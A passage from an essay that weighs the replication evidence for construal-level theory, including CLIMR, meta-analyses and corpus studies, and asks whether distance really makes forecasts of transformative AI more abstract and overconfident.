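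But their experiments did not test this directly. The students compared one opinion of a toaster with many opinions of the same toaster, whereas the outside view compares one case with many different cases. The researchers also supplied the averages, but a forecaster usually has to find the cases, decide which ones count, and record what happened in each, which is quite concrete work. Someone who only has the impression that new technologies take decades to spread is thinking abstractly, but she isn't using a record of past cases.

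### Choosing the wrong general feature

A general feature can stay stable for decades and still be the wrong basis for a forecast. Trope and Liberman observe that a mobile phone is both a communication device and a small object. Someone who wants to call a friend cares about its function, but a pickpocket cares about its size. Both features are stable, so we can't use stability to choose between them. Trope and Liberman say people choose according to their goals.

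Forecasters face the same choice with AI. A future system might be a product, a weapon, a worker or, as Hanson prefers, a descendant, and more than one of these descriptions could remain true for a long time. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a product will look up how markets and regulators dealt with earlier products, while one who thinks of it as a weapon will look up arms races. Both can use accurate records and still reach very different forecasts.

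To use the outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases that she treats as similar to the new one. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether innovation in AI would resemble earlier innovation. The outside view couldn't settle this for them, because they needed a reference class before they could apply it. A forecaster can try several classes. If she gets a 10% chance from one and 60% from another, her forecast depends mostly on her choice of class, and she should be less confident in either figure.

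The description she chooses can also lead her to miss evidence against it. Trope and Liberman say that people drop details that don't fit an abstract description, or reinterpret them to fit. For example, people who think of a slow ball game as exercise may forget that it was slow. A forecaster who has settled on "product" might similarly overlook signs that customers cannot control what they have bought.

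Abstraction also adds information. Describing playing ball as "having fun" implies that it is pleasant, and describing AI as a weapon suggests that somebody intends to use it against an enemy. An abstract forecast can therefore be wrong because of what it adds, even if it leaves out only trivial details.

### Whether the missing detail is unknown or absent

Leaving out detail is harmless only if the forecaster lowers her confidence to match. Trope and Liberman call people's extra confidence in distant predictions unwarranted. We can distinguish useful abstraction from abstraction bias by asking whether a forecaster treats the details she omits as unknown or assumes they don't exist.

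Take another invented case, a forecast of whether hospitals in some country will let AI read scans without a doctor by 2036. The forecaster pictures the technology and its cost, but not the regulators. If the regulators permit the practice, she thinks it has an 80% chance of happening, and if they forbid it, 10%. She has no idea which they will do, so she considers the two equally likely. Her forecast should then be

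0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

If she says 45%, she has allowed for the regulators by treating their decision as unknown, even though her picture leaves them out. If she says 80%, she has assumed that nobody could forbid the practice. Her picture is equally simple in both cases, so its simplicity alone doesn't show that she is biased.

To check whether the forecaster allowed for regulators, we can ask for her overall forecast first, then her forecast under each decision they might make, and then the probability of each decision. If the weighted average is close to her original number, she had probably allowed for the regulators from the start, while a large gap suggests that she hadn't. Simply asking her whether regulators exist wouldn't help, because she would say yes either way. The method works only for details she already knew about, since learning something new is a good reason to change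 a forecast. The questions might also make one of the decisions seem likelier to her.

The details missing from a forecast can include ways for an event to happen as well as obstacles to it. If a certain kind of accident could happen in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A forecaster who can't picture any of them might put that chance near zero.

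The test can therefore count against people who dismiss a danger from AI as well as people who are sure of one. It can also clear a forecaster whose picture looks naive. She may imagine Hanson's war with the robots without giving the robots any factions, and she makes no mistake if her probability of the war already allows for factions.

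## How well the link between distance and abstraction has replicated

Hanson's charge, unlike the defence of abstraction, depends on distance changing how people think. The first evidence that it does came from Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment with 32 people, which compared next year with tomorrow and found a large effect (d = 0.92). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

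In 2006 Fujita and colleagues ran the same kind of test with spatial distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York City (less than 3 miles away) or just outside Los Angeles (more than 3,000 miles away). The students then chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of 13 things they might do there. The Los Angeles group chose more of the abstract ones (d = 0.55, interval 0.06 to 1.03). When Calderon and colleagues obtained the original materials years later, they found that the published article had wrongly described the task as helping a friend to move, so a replication based on the article alone would have used a different task.

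Both experiments used the BIF, the questionnaire on everyday actions, and Sánchez and colleagues list several others that did. Liviatan and colleagues found an effect of 0.68 when comparing similar with dissimilar people in a sample of 34, and Wakslak and colleagues found 0.84 when comparing likely with unlikely events in a sample of 26. The confidence intervals for these effects start at 0.01 and 0.06, so both results only just reach statistical significance. A series of such results is typical of a literature with publication bias.

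The list also includes an unpublished study from 2009, in which Bar-Anan tested 897 people, far more than all the other studies combined. He found an effect of −0.18, with an interval from −0.32 to −0.05, meaning that participants thought slightly more concretely about the more distant time. Weighted by precision, all eight estimates average almost exactly zero. Without Bar-Anan's study, the average is about 0.41. One study shouldn't settle the matter, especially when no theory predicted its result, but a reader who knew only the published experiments wouldn't have known about it.

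### What 267 experiments add up to

In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses, which are statistical averages of many studies. One covered the direct effect and the other covered downstream effects, and both gave a medium-sized effect. Sánchez and colleagues report that the direct effect was d = 0.49 for time alone. Across all four kinds of distance, it was 0.51 in laboratory studies but only 0.15 in online ones.

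Effects were larger in studies with larger gaps in time. The effect seemed larger when the near and far dates were two years apart than when they were two months apart, and larger when the near date was two weeks away than when it was one day away. This would matter a great deal for AI forecasts, which can look decades ahead. But the finding comes from comparing different studies, not from assigning gaps at random, so the studies with longer gaps may also have used different questions or different people.

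Soderberg and colleagues also found larger effects with measures that could register both abstract and concrete thinking. The BIF is one such measure, because choosing an abstract answer means rejecting a concrete one, so we expect it to detect the effect relatively well.

Averaging studies in a meta-analysis reduces random error but can't remove errors the studies share, such as publication bias. Soderberg and her co-workers found signs of this bias and corrected for it. The low end of their corrected interval was 0.23, which would still be a respectable effect for social psychology.

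Other researchers thought this correction far too mild. Calderon and colleagues describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Maier and colleagues, who found that the literature contained many more positive results than it should. The median experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants, and a study of that size has about a 55% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. Even if the true effect were that large, nearly half of these studies should have failed to find it. If almost every study in a literature succeeds, either some failures are missing or some researchers analysed their data in several ways and reported the one that worked.

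Maier and colleagues then estimated what the average would be without the bias. Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits several models of how results go missing and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. The corrected direct effect was close to zero.

Sánchez and colleagues warn that the corrected estimate can be very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions about missing studies. Combining several models makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't help if all of them are wrong about what happened to the missing studies. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to distrust the medium effect, but a much weaker reason to believe that the effect is zero.

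Two years earlier, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had reached a harsher verdict on his blog, Replication Index. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), he examined the distribution of significant results in the literature and concluded that they provided no credible evidence for construal-level effects. He could not rule out that all of them were false positives, because his estimate of the false-positive rate was so uncertain. He also predicted that CLIMR, which Calderon and others were then planning, would find an effect below 0.2, even if its huge sample made that effect statistically significant.

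### Repeating the experiments

Most early attempts to repeat construal-level experiments tested downstream effects of distance, such as changes in moral judgement. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts are distant. Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. Žeželj and Jokić tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but their result for social distance agreed with the 2008 finding.

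McCarthy and colleagues (*An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, 2018) had several laboratories repeat an experiment on how people form impressions of others. Calderon and colleagues count this study among the replications with a null or reversed result.

These failures are hard to interpret because distance may not make people think abstractly, or it may do so without changing their moral judgements and impressions. Only the first possibility threatens the whole theory. One earlier replication did test the direct effect of distance on abstraction. In 2020, Calderon and three co-workers repeated an experiment by Wakslak and colleagues on whether people think more abstractly about unlikely events, and their results also failed to support the original.

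The best evidence for the theory is a 2021 experiment by Sánchez and colleagues, which found an effect of 0.28 for time. They preregistered their sample size, analysis and exclusion criteria, which left little room to choose an analysis that gave a favourable result. They also worked harder than the 1998 experimenters to make participants feel the distance. Students at the University of California, Davis, identified the date one day or one year away, then spent a minute imagining their lives at that time. The researchers excluded anyone who entered the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame.

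Students who imagined next year chose the abstract description for an average of 13.9 of the 25 items, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined tomorrow. The interval for d runs from 0.10 to 0.46, which excludes both zero and the 0.49 from the 2015 meta-analysis. Sánchez and her co-workers had also predicted, from inconsistent pilot studies, that the effect would appear only when all 25 items were on one screen, but it was about the same when they spread the items over several screens.

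Results were worse in a much broader test. The Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS)'s *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a SIPS meeting in Budapest, repeated 20 randomly selected published construal-level studies with samples 2.5 times as large. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was below r = 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2.

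The audit is valuable because it selected experiments at random. People who repeat a famous experiment may choose one they already doubt, and a defender can always reply that the other experiments are better. The audit's replications had 326 participants on average and 6,513 in total. A replication of average size would detect an effect of 0.5 more than 99% of the time, but would miss an effect of 0.2 more often than not. Nineteen failures would therefore be almost impossible if the typical effect were medium-sized, but they are easier to reconcile with effects that are real but very small.

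### The multilab test

CLIMR was designed to measure the direct effect precisely enough to settle such disputes. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people in 15 languages. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and each experiment had more than a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2.

To choose what to repeat, Calderon and colleagues screened 106 experiments and tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think abstractly or concretely. Only the BIF worked as intended, with a very large effect (d = 1.42). They left out perceptual tasks, such as recognising objects from fragments, on Liberman's advice. They chose the 1998 experiment for time and the 2006 experiment for space. They found no suitable experiment on social distance or likelihood, so they designed new ones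 on the same plan.

In the experiment on space, participants imagined a new apartment either near their own city or near a distant one in the same country. People in Gothenburg, for example, imagined living just outside Gothenburg or just outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 km away. For social distance, they imagined someone else doing the actions. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. For likelihood, they imagined helping a friend who would move only if he got a job. He put his chances of getting it at either 95% or 5%.

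The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts. The third column corrects for how pleasant the answers sounded, and the last shows how much farther away the distant version felt.

| Distance | Effect on abstraction (d) | After correction (d) | Felt distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
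| Time | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.98 |
| Space | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 1.22 |
| Social | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.006 (−0.05 to 0.07) | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 1.98 |

Schimmack's prediction was correct. Only time had the effect that the theory predicts, and the effect was less than a tenth of the size that Liberman and Trope had found. On the 19-item questionnaire, people chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average for next year and 9.09 times for tomorrow. The group someone was in explained about 0.16% of the variation in scores. A researcher would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and no earlier experiment on the direct effect had come close to that chance.

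The reversed result for social distance, which looks the most damaging to the theory, arose because abstract descriptions on the BIF usually sound nicer than concrete ones. For example, "showing friendliness" is more flattering than "saying hello". People were kinder to Hannah, who resembled them, so they chose more of the pleasant descriptions for her, and these were usually the abstract ones. A reviewer had spotted the problem before the data came in. When Calderon and colleagues estimated what people would choose if both descriptions sounded equally pleasant, the reversal disappeared and almost no effect remained.

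The same correction raised the effect of time from 0.08 to 0.12 and moved its interval further from zero, which is more favourable to the theory. But the corrected estimate relies on the few items whose two answers are about equally pleasant, because most abstract answers on the BIF sound better than the concrete ones.

The answers to individual items also cast doubt on the time effect. For five of the 19 items, people chose the abstract description clearly more often for next year, and for another five they chose it clearly less often. Chance alone would produce about one clear result among 19 items, so the date probably did affect how people described these actions, but it didn't consistently push them towards abstraction.

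The date may change what people take the action to be. "Reading tomorrow" could mean an hour with a book, while "reading next year" sounds like a habit, and a year of reading adds up to knowledge. Sánchez's students chose "gaining knowledge" over "following lines of print" 63% of the time for tomorrow and 79% for next year, one of the biggest shifts on their questionnaire. For picking an apple, the abstract answer, "getting something to eat", fell from 78% for tomorrow to 69% for next year. If answers depend on such details of each action, the average shift toward abstract answers could be larger, smaller or negative for a different set of actions.

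### The case against CLIMR

The journal that published CLIMR also published two commentaries on it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication fell short of the usual standards of psychological research, citing participants who were inattentive or not answering in their native language, translations that lost the point of the questions, and manipulations that were confusing, weak or confounded with how pleasant things sounded. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which found an effect of time.

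Inattention was common. At the end of the questionnaire, 17% of participants, and more than 21% in the experiment on time, could not pick out the instruction they had received from six options. Excluding them hardly changed the results. The effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its interval now included zero (−0.004 to 0.17).

The objection also requires a lot of inattention. If inattentive people show no effect and attentive people show the medium effect of 0.5, 84% of the sample would have to be inattentive to bring the average down to 0.08. If attentive people instead show the effect of 0.28 that Sánchez and her co-workers found, 71% would still have to be inattentive. Some of those who passed the check were no doubt careless when they filled in the BIF, but hardly that many.

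Language is harder to rule out. The laboratories checked their translations by having them independently translated back into English, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by country or language. If bad translation had hidden a substantial effect, that effect should still have appeared in the English-speaking countries. But this comparison is less precise than one would expect from the headline numbers, because American laboratories tested about 640 people in the experiment on time, which would be enough to estimate their own effect only to within about 0.15 in either direction. Comparing languages also cannot identify people who took the study in a second language, because the questionnaire asked for nationality and ethnicity but not native language.

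The critics have a stronger point about the manipulation of time. People in the distant group read the words "next year" in the instructions and in each item, but they didn't have to pause and imagine it. The phrase is also ambiguous, since someone who took part in December 2023 could reasonably have thought of an action a few weeks away. Sánchez's students, by contrast, had to find the exact date a year ahead.

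CLIMR checked whether the distances felt different, but it asked each person about an experiment they had not taken part in. The critics object that this did not check the actual manipulations. Calderon and colleagues did this so that earlier answers and faulty memories would not distort the ratings. That is sensible, but it means we know how distant "next year" felt to people asked about it directly, not to people choosing between descriptions of painting a room. Even when people were asked directly, the difference was smaller than one might expect. At d = 0.98, a random rating of "next year" would be more distant than a random rating of "tomorrow" only about three times in four.

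Still, weak manipulations can't explain the results as a whole. Likelihood changed felt distance the most but barely changed abstraction, while time changed felt distance the least and, after the correction, changed abstraction the most. Laboratories where the distances felt more different didn't find larger effects either. The objection also applies to the original 1998 experiment, which used nearly the same instructions on 32 people. If reading "next year" is too weak to affect how people think, then that experiment's effect of 0.92 was mostly luck.

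Defenders could reply that the 1998 experiment was slightly different. Liberman and Trope's participants described seven activities in their own words before they filled in the BIF, and this may have drawn them further into the imagined time. CLIMR dropped this step because reviewers advised against it and because so many written answers in 15 languages would have been unmanageable to analyse. A large experiment could test whether the difference matters, but it would have to matter a great deal to account for the gap between 0.92 and 0.08.

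CLIMR also found an effect of time, so the effect found in the reanalysis and the new study challenges it less than it might seem. The two sides still need to settle how large the effect is. A new study is stronger evidence on this than a reanalysis of selected data, because researchers who already know the results can select data that favour their view, even without meaning to.

CLIMR's 0.08 and the 0.28 from Sánchez and her co-workers are also more compatible than they look. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. CLIMR's data suggest that the true effect in a new laboratory would usually lie between −0.13 and 0.29, which just includes 0.28. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 0.11, and adding Bar-Anan's unpublished study lowers it to about 0.05. Sánchez's method may be better at making people feel the distance,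 in which case 0.28 is the fairer estimate for someone who stops to imagine the future. For someone who merely reads a date, the effect is probably closer to 0.1 or less.

The other commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, accepts that the results cast doubt on the strength and generality of the link, but raises concerns about the design and measurement. It recommends that psychologists stop declaring theories successes or failures and record their claims in an open, standard form that can be revised as evidence comes in. This might well improve construal-level theory, which does not specify how large its effects should be or how strong a manipulation must be to produce them. But it would not help a critic of AI forecasts whose current argument depends on the effect being large.

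### A small cause and its supposed consequences

Hanson's list of far-mode habits depends on abstraction to connect distance with overconfidence, grand values and the rest. Calderon and colleagues ask how a direct effect this small could account for the much larger downstream effects in the literature. The problem is partly one of multiplication. If distance changes one thing only by changing another, then

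downstream effect = effect of distance on abstraction × effect of abstraction on the outcome,

with both measured in standard deviations. Suppose that raising a person's abstraction by one standard deviation raises her confidence in a forecast by half of one, which would be a strong influence. With a direct effect of 0.08, moving the forecast from tomorrow to next year would then raise her confidence by only 0.04. With a direct effect of 0.28 it would rise by 0.14.

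The larger downstream effects could still be real. Distance might affect confidence without making people think more abstractly, for example because nobody will check a forecast for 2060 any time soon. But a critic who relies on that explanation can no longer assume that a forecaster who is overconfident about the distant future will also see it as simpler or more unified.

Arguing from one kind of distance to another also becomes riskier. Construal-level theory treats the four kinds as versions of the same thing, and an influential 2007 experiment by Bar-Anan and colleagues supported this. A recent preprint re-examined their work and states its result in its title, *Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance*. In CLIMR too, time was the only kind of distance with a clear effect in the predicted direction. Transformative AI may be remote in several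 ways at once, but there is no good evidence that these distances combine to make people think about it more abstractly.

### From next year to 2060

CLIMR compared tomorrow with next year, whereas AI forecasts often compare next year with a time decades away. How the result extends to those forecasts depends on how people experience time. If they feel it in ratios, the step from next year to 2060 would feel smaller than the one CLIMR tested, because it multiplies the delay by about 33 rather than 365, and its effect on abstraction should be smaller too. If they instead feel every additional year equally, the step to 2060 is more than 30 times as large, and the effect could be substantial. Both rules imply that moving the near date further off should weaken the effect, but the meta-analytic effect was larger when the near date was two weeks away than when it was one day away, so extrapolating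 to 2060 is mostly guesswork.

Calderon and colleagues also point out that the BIF covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction: whether people think about why they do something or how. It doesn't measure whether they sort things into broad categories or think about causes rather than effects. People could therefore tend to see the distant future in broad categories without this raising their scores in CLIMR. Calderon and colleagues mention newer work suggesting that a modified BIF may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

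The actions on the BIF are also familiar ones, such as locking a door, which participants will know how to do next year as well as they do today. Nobody has experience with transformative AI, and distance might have more influence on how people picture something when they know few facts about it. But a vague picture of AI in 2060 could then come from the lack of facts rather than from distance. To separate the two, an experimenter could give everyone the same detailed description of an AI system, tell half of them that it will arrive in 2028 and the other half in 2060, and test whether the second group pictures it more abstractly.

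## Whether distant events look simpler, more purposeful and more unified

CLIMR tested whether people describe familiar actions by their purpose or by their means. Hanson's complaint is about how people picture distant events and what those pictures lead them to expect. Psychologists have studied this more directly by asking people to imagine future events, measuring how abstract their words are, and comparing predictions for next week with predictions for next year. Some of the effects are much larger than the 0.08 that Calderon and colleagues found for time, but the controls are usually weaker, and it is often unclear whether an effect comes from distance or from something that accompanies it.

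### Imagined futures

D'Argembeau and Van der Linden (2004), in *Phenomenal Characteristics Associated with Projecting Oneself Back into the Past*, asked 40 students at the University of Liège to imagine one good and one bad event that might happen to them within a year, and one of each that might happen in five to ten years. The students closed their eyes and imagined each event for a minute, then rated how much they had seen, heard and smelled, and how clear the place and the time of day were. They did the same for four memories.

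Near events had more sensory detail, a clearer setting and a stronger feeling of living through the event in advance. For memories and imagined events combined, the average student's drop in sensory detail from near to distant events was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of that drop across students. This is a sizeable effect, but it isn't directly comparable with CLIMR's figures, which measure differences between separate groups of people.

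However, the students chose their own events, and the kinds they chose differed with distance. More than half of the good events in the coming year were successes at school or work, whereas the distant ones were mostly weddings, children and success at work. Half of the near bad events were failures at school, and 69% of the distant ones were accidents, illnesses or deaths in the family. A student has sat dozens of exams but has probably never been married. She may imagine an exam more vividly than her wedding because she has more memories to draw on.

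Later work by the same researchers supports this explanation. In *Predicting the phenomenology*, D'Argembeau and Van der Linden report that how vivid an imagined event is depends largely on how familiar its place, people and objects are. They link distance in time to the viewpoint from which people picture the event instead. In their 2004 study, students more often saw distant events from the outside, as if watching themselves. *In the Eyes of the Future* describes a small experiment with a similar result.

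The design of the 2004 study could also have exaggerated the difference. Every student imagined both near and distant events, so some may have rated near events as more vivid because they thought they should be. Assigning different people to each date avoids this problem, and near and distant events can then differ in little more than how clearly people picture the place.

Other results are mixed. *On the Role of Personal Semantic Memory and Temporal Distance* cites several studies in which more distant events came with less imagery. But in *Using an episodic specificity induction to improve children’s future thinking*, about 60 children described near and distant future events with similar specificity (a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero). Their descriptions of the recent past were clearly more specific than those of either future. In *The role of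 temporal distance of the events on the spatiotemporal dynamics*, participants succeeded more often at imagining events more than five years away than events in the near future.

The vividness effect and CLIMR's near-null result could both be right. The actions on the BIF are equally familiar at any date, but when people imagine their own futures, how much they know also changes with the date. They could therefore imagine distant events in less detail because they know less about them, rather than because of the distance itself, and that would not support Hanson's charge.

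People can also picture an event in little detail without believing it will be simple. A student may picture her wedding without bad weather, traffic or a drunk guest, and still expect all three. To find out whether she thinks the wedding will be simple, a researcher would have to ask her how many things could go wrong, or how surprised she would be if the day didn't go to plan.

### The words people use

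Studies of large collections of text avoid some problems of laboratory experiments, because nobody asked the writers to imagine anything. These studies use a dictionary of about 40,000 English words that people rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). "Spirituality" scores 1.14, for example, and "gunfire" 4.66. Each text's score is the average of its words' scores.

*Concreteness and Psychological Distance in Natural Language Use* (Snefjella and Kuperman, 2015) applied this method to tweets about 30 large American cities and to messages on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. *Event construal and temporal distance in natural language* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2016) used 1.7 million tweets, collected during one week of August 2014, that mentioned future dates. In all these comparisons, people wrote more abstractly about whatever was more distant.

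| What the writers mentioned | Fall in concreteness, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A city, from its centre to thousands of kilometres away | 0.5 | Snefjella and Kuperman |
| Today or yesterday, compared with the last or next century | 0.4 | Snefjella and Kuperman |
| Next week, compared with next year | 0.21 | Bhatia and Walasek |
| Family members, compared with foreigners | 0.15 | Snefjella and Kuperman |
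| A few years ago, compared with centuries ago | 0.1 | Snefjella and Kuperman |

The tweets about next week and next year differ by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.49), far more than CLIMR found for tomorrow and next year. But people tweet about different things when they mention different dates, such as dentist appointments and concerts for next week, or resolutions and hopes for next year. Both pairs of researchers acknowledge this problem.

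The curve for cities suggests another explanation, that people write more concretely about a city when they are in it and can see its streets and eat its food. Concreteness falls steeply within about 30 km of the centre, more slowly after that, and hardly at all beyond 100 km. Someone 150 km away writes about as abstractly as someone on the opposite coast, who should write more abstractly if distance itself produced abstraction. Snefjella and Kuperman also suggest that immediate experience plays a large part. They found a similar bend in the curve for past events at about 37 years, close to the average age of social-media users, and speculate that it separates events within people's lifetimes from earlier ones.

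If experience explains the curve, people might picture 2035 and 2060 about equally abstractly, because nobody has experienced either year.

Snefjella and Kuperman tried to separate distance from experience by looking only at texts that mentioned death, which people encounter in every place and period. Concreteness still fell with distance, in 354 tweets and 3,735 Usenet extracts. But the test doesn't fully separate the two, because a writer will usually know more about a neighbour who died last year than about someone who died 80 years ago.

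Bhatia and Walasek had a better way to hold the topic fixed. They measured how the wording of 25,461 *New York Times* articles about five American presidential elections changed as each election approached and receded. Articles were more concrete the closer they were to the election. If we take the rounded coefficient at face value, an article written a year away would score about 0.06 points lower for concreteness than one written a day away, or roughly half the standard deviation across articles. They found a similar pattern in 8,316 articles about three public holidays.

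Even so, Bhatia and Walasek did not control for the type of article, and newspapers print different kinds of articles about an election at different times. They report rallies and queues at polling stations close to the day, and may print more analysis a year before. Snyder (2026), in *The weight of words*, scored more than two million *New York Times* articles with the same dictionary and found large differences between kinds of article. The opening paragraphs of news reports averaged 2.60, compared with 2.46 for opinion pieces. If opinion replaced news in about 40% of the coverage, the average would fall by 0.06 even if journalists pictured the election no differently. Snyder did not measure distance, so it is unknown whether the mix shifts this much.

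Experiments can hold the subject constant. In *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures*, about 460 people wrote about images in either close or distant language. Distant language scored 3.50 for abstractness and close language 3.37, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. But the experimenters told people using distant language to avoid words such as "I", which partly dictated the vocabulary being measured.

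There is also some doubt about the dictionary method itself. In *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, Yeomans compared many automatic measures of concreteness on advice and plans written by 9,780 people, and found that many had little or no validity there. For instance, they ignore word order and don't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Such errors mostly add noise, so they probably didn't create the trends in tweets and news, but they make it risky to infer from a score how abstractly a person was thinking.

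Abstract wording doesn't imply confidence in a simple future either. *Mental time travel ability influences the representation of events and emotional expressions* describes another analysis of the *New York Times*, in which abstract and uncertain language tended to occur together and became more common with distance. People who write vaguely about distant events may be admitting that they don't know the details, as a careful forecaster should.

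### Thinking one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth, which Hanson used to explain overconfidence about the future, is closer to a real belief that things are simple. For example, most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

In a 2010 paper that Hanson quotes at length on Overcoming Bias, Alter and colleagues reported six studies of how abstract thinking affects the illusion that we understand things better than we do. People who described 13 everyday behaviours more abstractly overestimated their understanding more. People judged their knowledge of three mechanical devices more accurately when the researchers presented the devices in terms of their parts. In another study, participants who had explained why they did things such as getting dressed overestimated their understanding more than those who had explained how. People also overestimated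 how well they understood the policies of their favourite candidate in the 2008 presidential election, and did so more if they thought abstractly.

Hanson quotes no sample or effect sizes, and the studies seem to have no direct replication. The cause of the illusion is also unsettled. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, a later paper on the illusion, lists explanations besides abstraction. For example, people who have a phone with internet access may mistake being able to look something up for knowing it.

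In the studies Hanson quotes, Alter and colleagues varied or measured abstraction, not distance. Their results could be correct even if distance had no effect on abstraction. Someone who habitually thinks about what AI is for, and never about how it works, would overestimate her understanding of next month's AI as well. The studies are a reason to distrust distant forecasts in particular only to the extent that distance makes people think abstractly, and CLIMR suggests that distance in time does so only slightly.

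### Character and purpose

Research on purpose has mostly been about character. People tend to explain others' behavior by lasting traits even when circumstances would explain it just as well, which psychologists call correspondence bias. For example, an observer may conclude that an unemployed woman is lazy when nobody has offered her fair work. Nussbaum, Trope and Liberman (2003) asked whether this bias is stronger in predictions about the distant future.

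In *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002) describe one of their experiments, in which participants read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon. Some learned that the writer had chosen what to argue, and others that the writer had no choice. They then predicted how likely the writer was to express the same opinion in the near or the distant future. Learning that the writer had no choice made participants less confident in their predictions for the near future, but not for the distant future.

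This looks like a real error, unlike most of the findings here. An essay that someone had to write is equally poor evidence of the writer's opinions whether the prediction is for next week or next year. Participants seem to have taken this into account for only one of the two dates. Liberman and colleagues give neither the sample nor the size of the effect, so it is harder to say how often participants made the mistake.

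Studies of past events have mostly found the same pattern. Liberman and colleagues cite five studies in which people relied more on character to explain behaviour in the distant past than in the recent past, and one exception, by Burger in 1986. The causation may also run the other way. *Zooming in and out of semantics* cites a study in which people who explained somebody's behaviour by general character felt more socially distant from that person than people who explained the same behaviour by circumstances. So a person might feel remote from an AI company because they already think of it as greedy.

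The trait experiments support part of the claim that distant events look more purposeful. They suggest that when people are already thinking about an agent, distance makes them neglect the pressures on that agent. For example, people imagining an AI laboratory in 2045 might attribute its conduct to its leaders' recklessness and overlook the pressure from competitors and creditors.

Traits differ from goals, however. Laziness, for example, is a trait but not a plan. Liberman and colleagues expect people to think of distant others in terms of traits rather than goals specific to a situation, so their theory does not straightforwardly predict that a distant future will seem full of schemers. It might instead seem full of people and machines with fixed personalities, who are greedy or kind in everything they do.

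The essay experiment also can't show whether distance makes people see agents where there are none, because everybody knew the essay had a writer. To test this, an experimenter would need an event with no known cause. She could describe a week-long blackout in a city, in either 2027 or 2050, and ask for the probability that somebody caused it deliberately. A higher answer for 2050 would be evidence of the bias, unless people had good reasons to expect more sabotage by then.

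### Good days, bad days and ordinary weeks

The main evidence on coherence comes from four studies that Liberman and colleagues published in 2002. In one, 160 Columbia students imagined a good day or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year away. They listed what would happen and rated each event from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). The researchers analysed answers from 141 of the students.

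Students rated good days more positively when they were a year away than when they were tomorrow (an average of 2.49 compared with 2.25), and bad days more negatively (−1.98 compared with −1.81). A student's ratings of the events within a day also varied less for a distant day (a standard deviation of 0.70) than for tomorrow (0.84), a difference between the groups of about d = 0.40. So students imagined a good day next year as more uniformly good than a good day tomorrow, which might include a dull lecture.

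This result resembles the way people talk about AI, which they tend to describe as leading to paradise or catastrophe, with little in between. Liberman and colleagues point out that the result may have a mundane explanation. A student asked to imagine a good day a year from now might think of the best day she could have within the year, such as a graduation. She would then be imagining a different kind of day rather than picturing the same day differently. The two findings also aren't fully independent, because ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

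In their next study, the researchers therefore gave 64 students at Indiana University the same list of 31 everyday tasks, such as attending classes, keeping calm and getting enough sleep. The students rated how well they expected to cope with each task, on a scale from 1 to 7, either next week or during a week a year away. Their predictions varied less from task to task for the distant week, with an average standard deviation of 1.20, compared with 1.44 for the next week (d ≈ 0.59). They did not expect to cope significantly better overall in the distant week.

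But predictions should vary less when people know less. A weather forecaster may predict 14°C for tomorrow and 22°C for Friday. For two days in the same week next year, she will give the seasonal average both times. She doesn't believe that the two days will be equally warm. If a forecaster makes the best guesses that her information allows, then

spread of guesses = r × spread of outcomes,

where r is the correlation between her guesses and what happens. A student may know that an essay is due on Thursday and that she will sleep badly, but she can't know this about a week next year. Suppose her guesses have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome for next week and 0.5 for the distant week. The spread of her guesses should then fall by a sixth, from 1.44 to 1.20, which is exactly the fall that the researchers observed. These correlations are invented, but they are not strange, so the students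 may have been reasoning well.

A lack of information doesn't explain the guesses about good and bad days as easily, because it should pull them towards the average, and they moved away from it. However, the content changed in that study, and the study that kept the content fixed found only the pattern that a sensible forecaster would produce.

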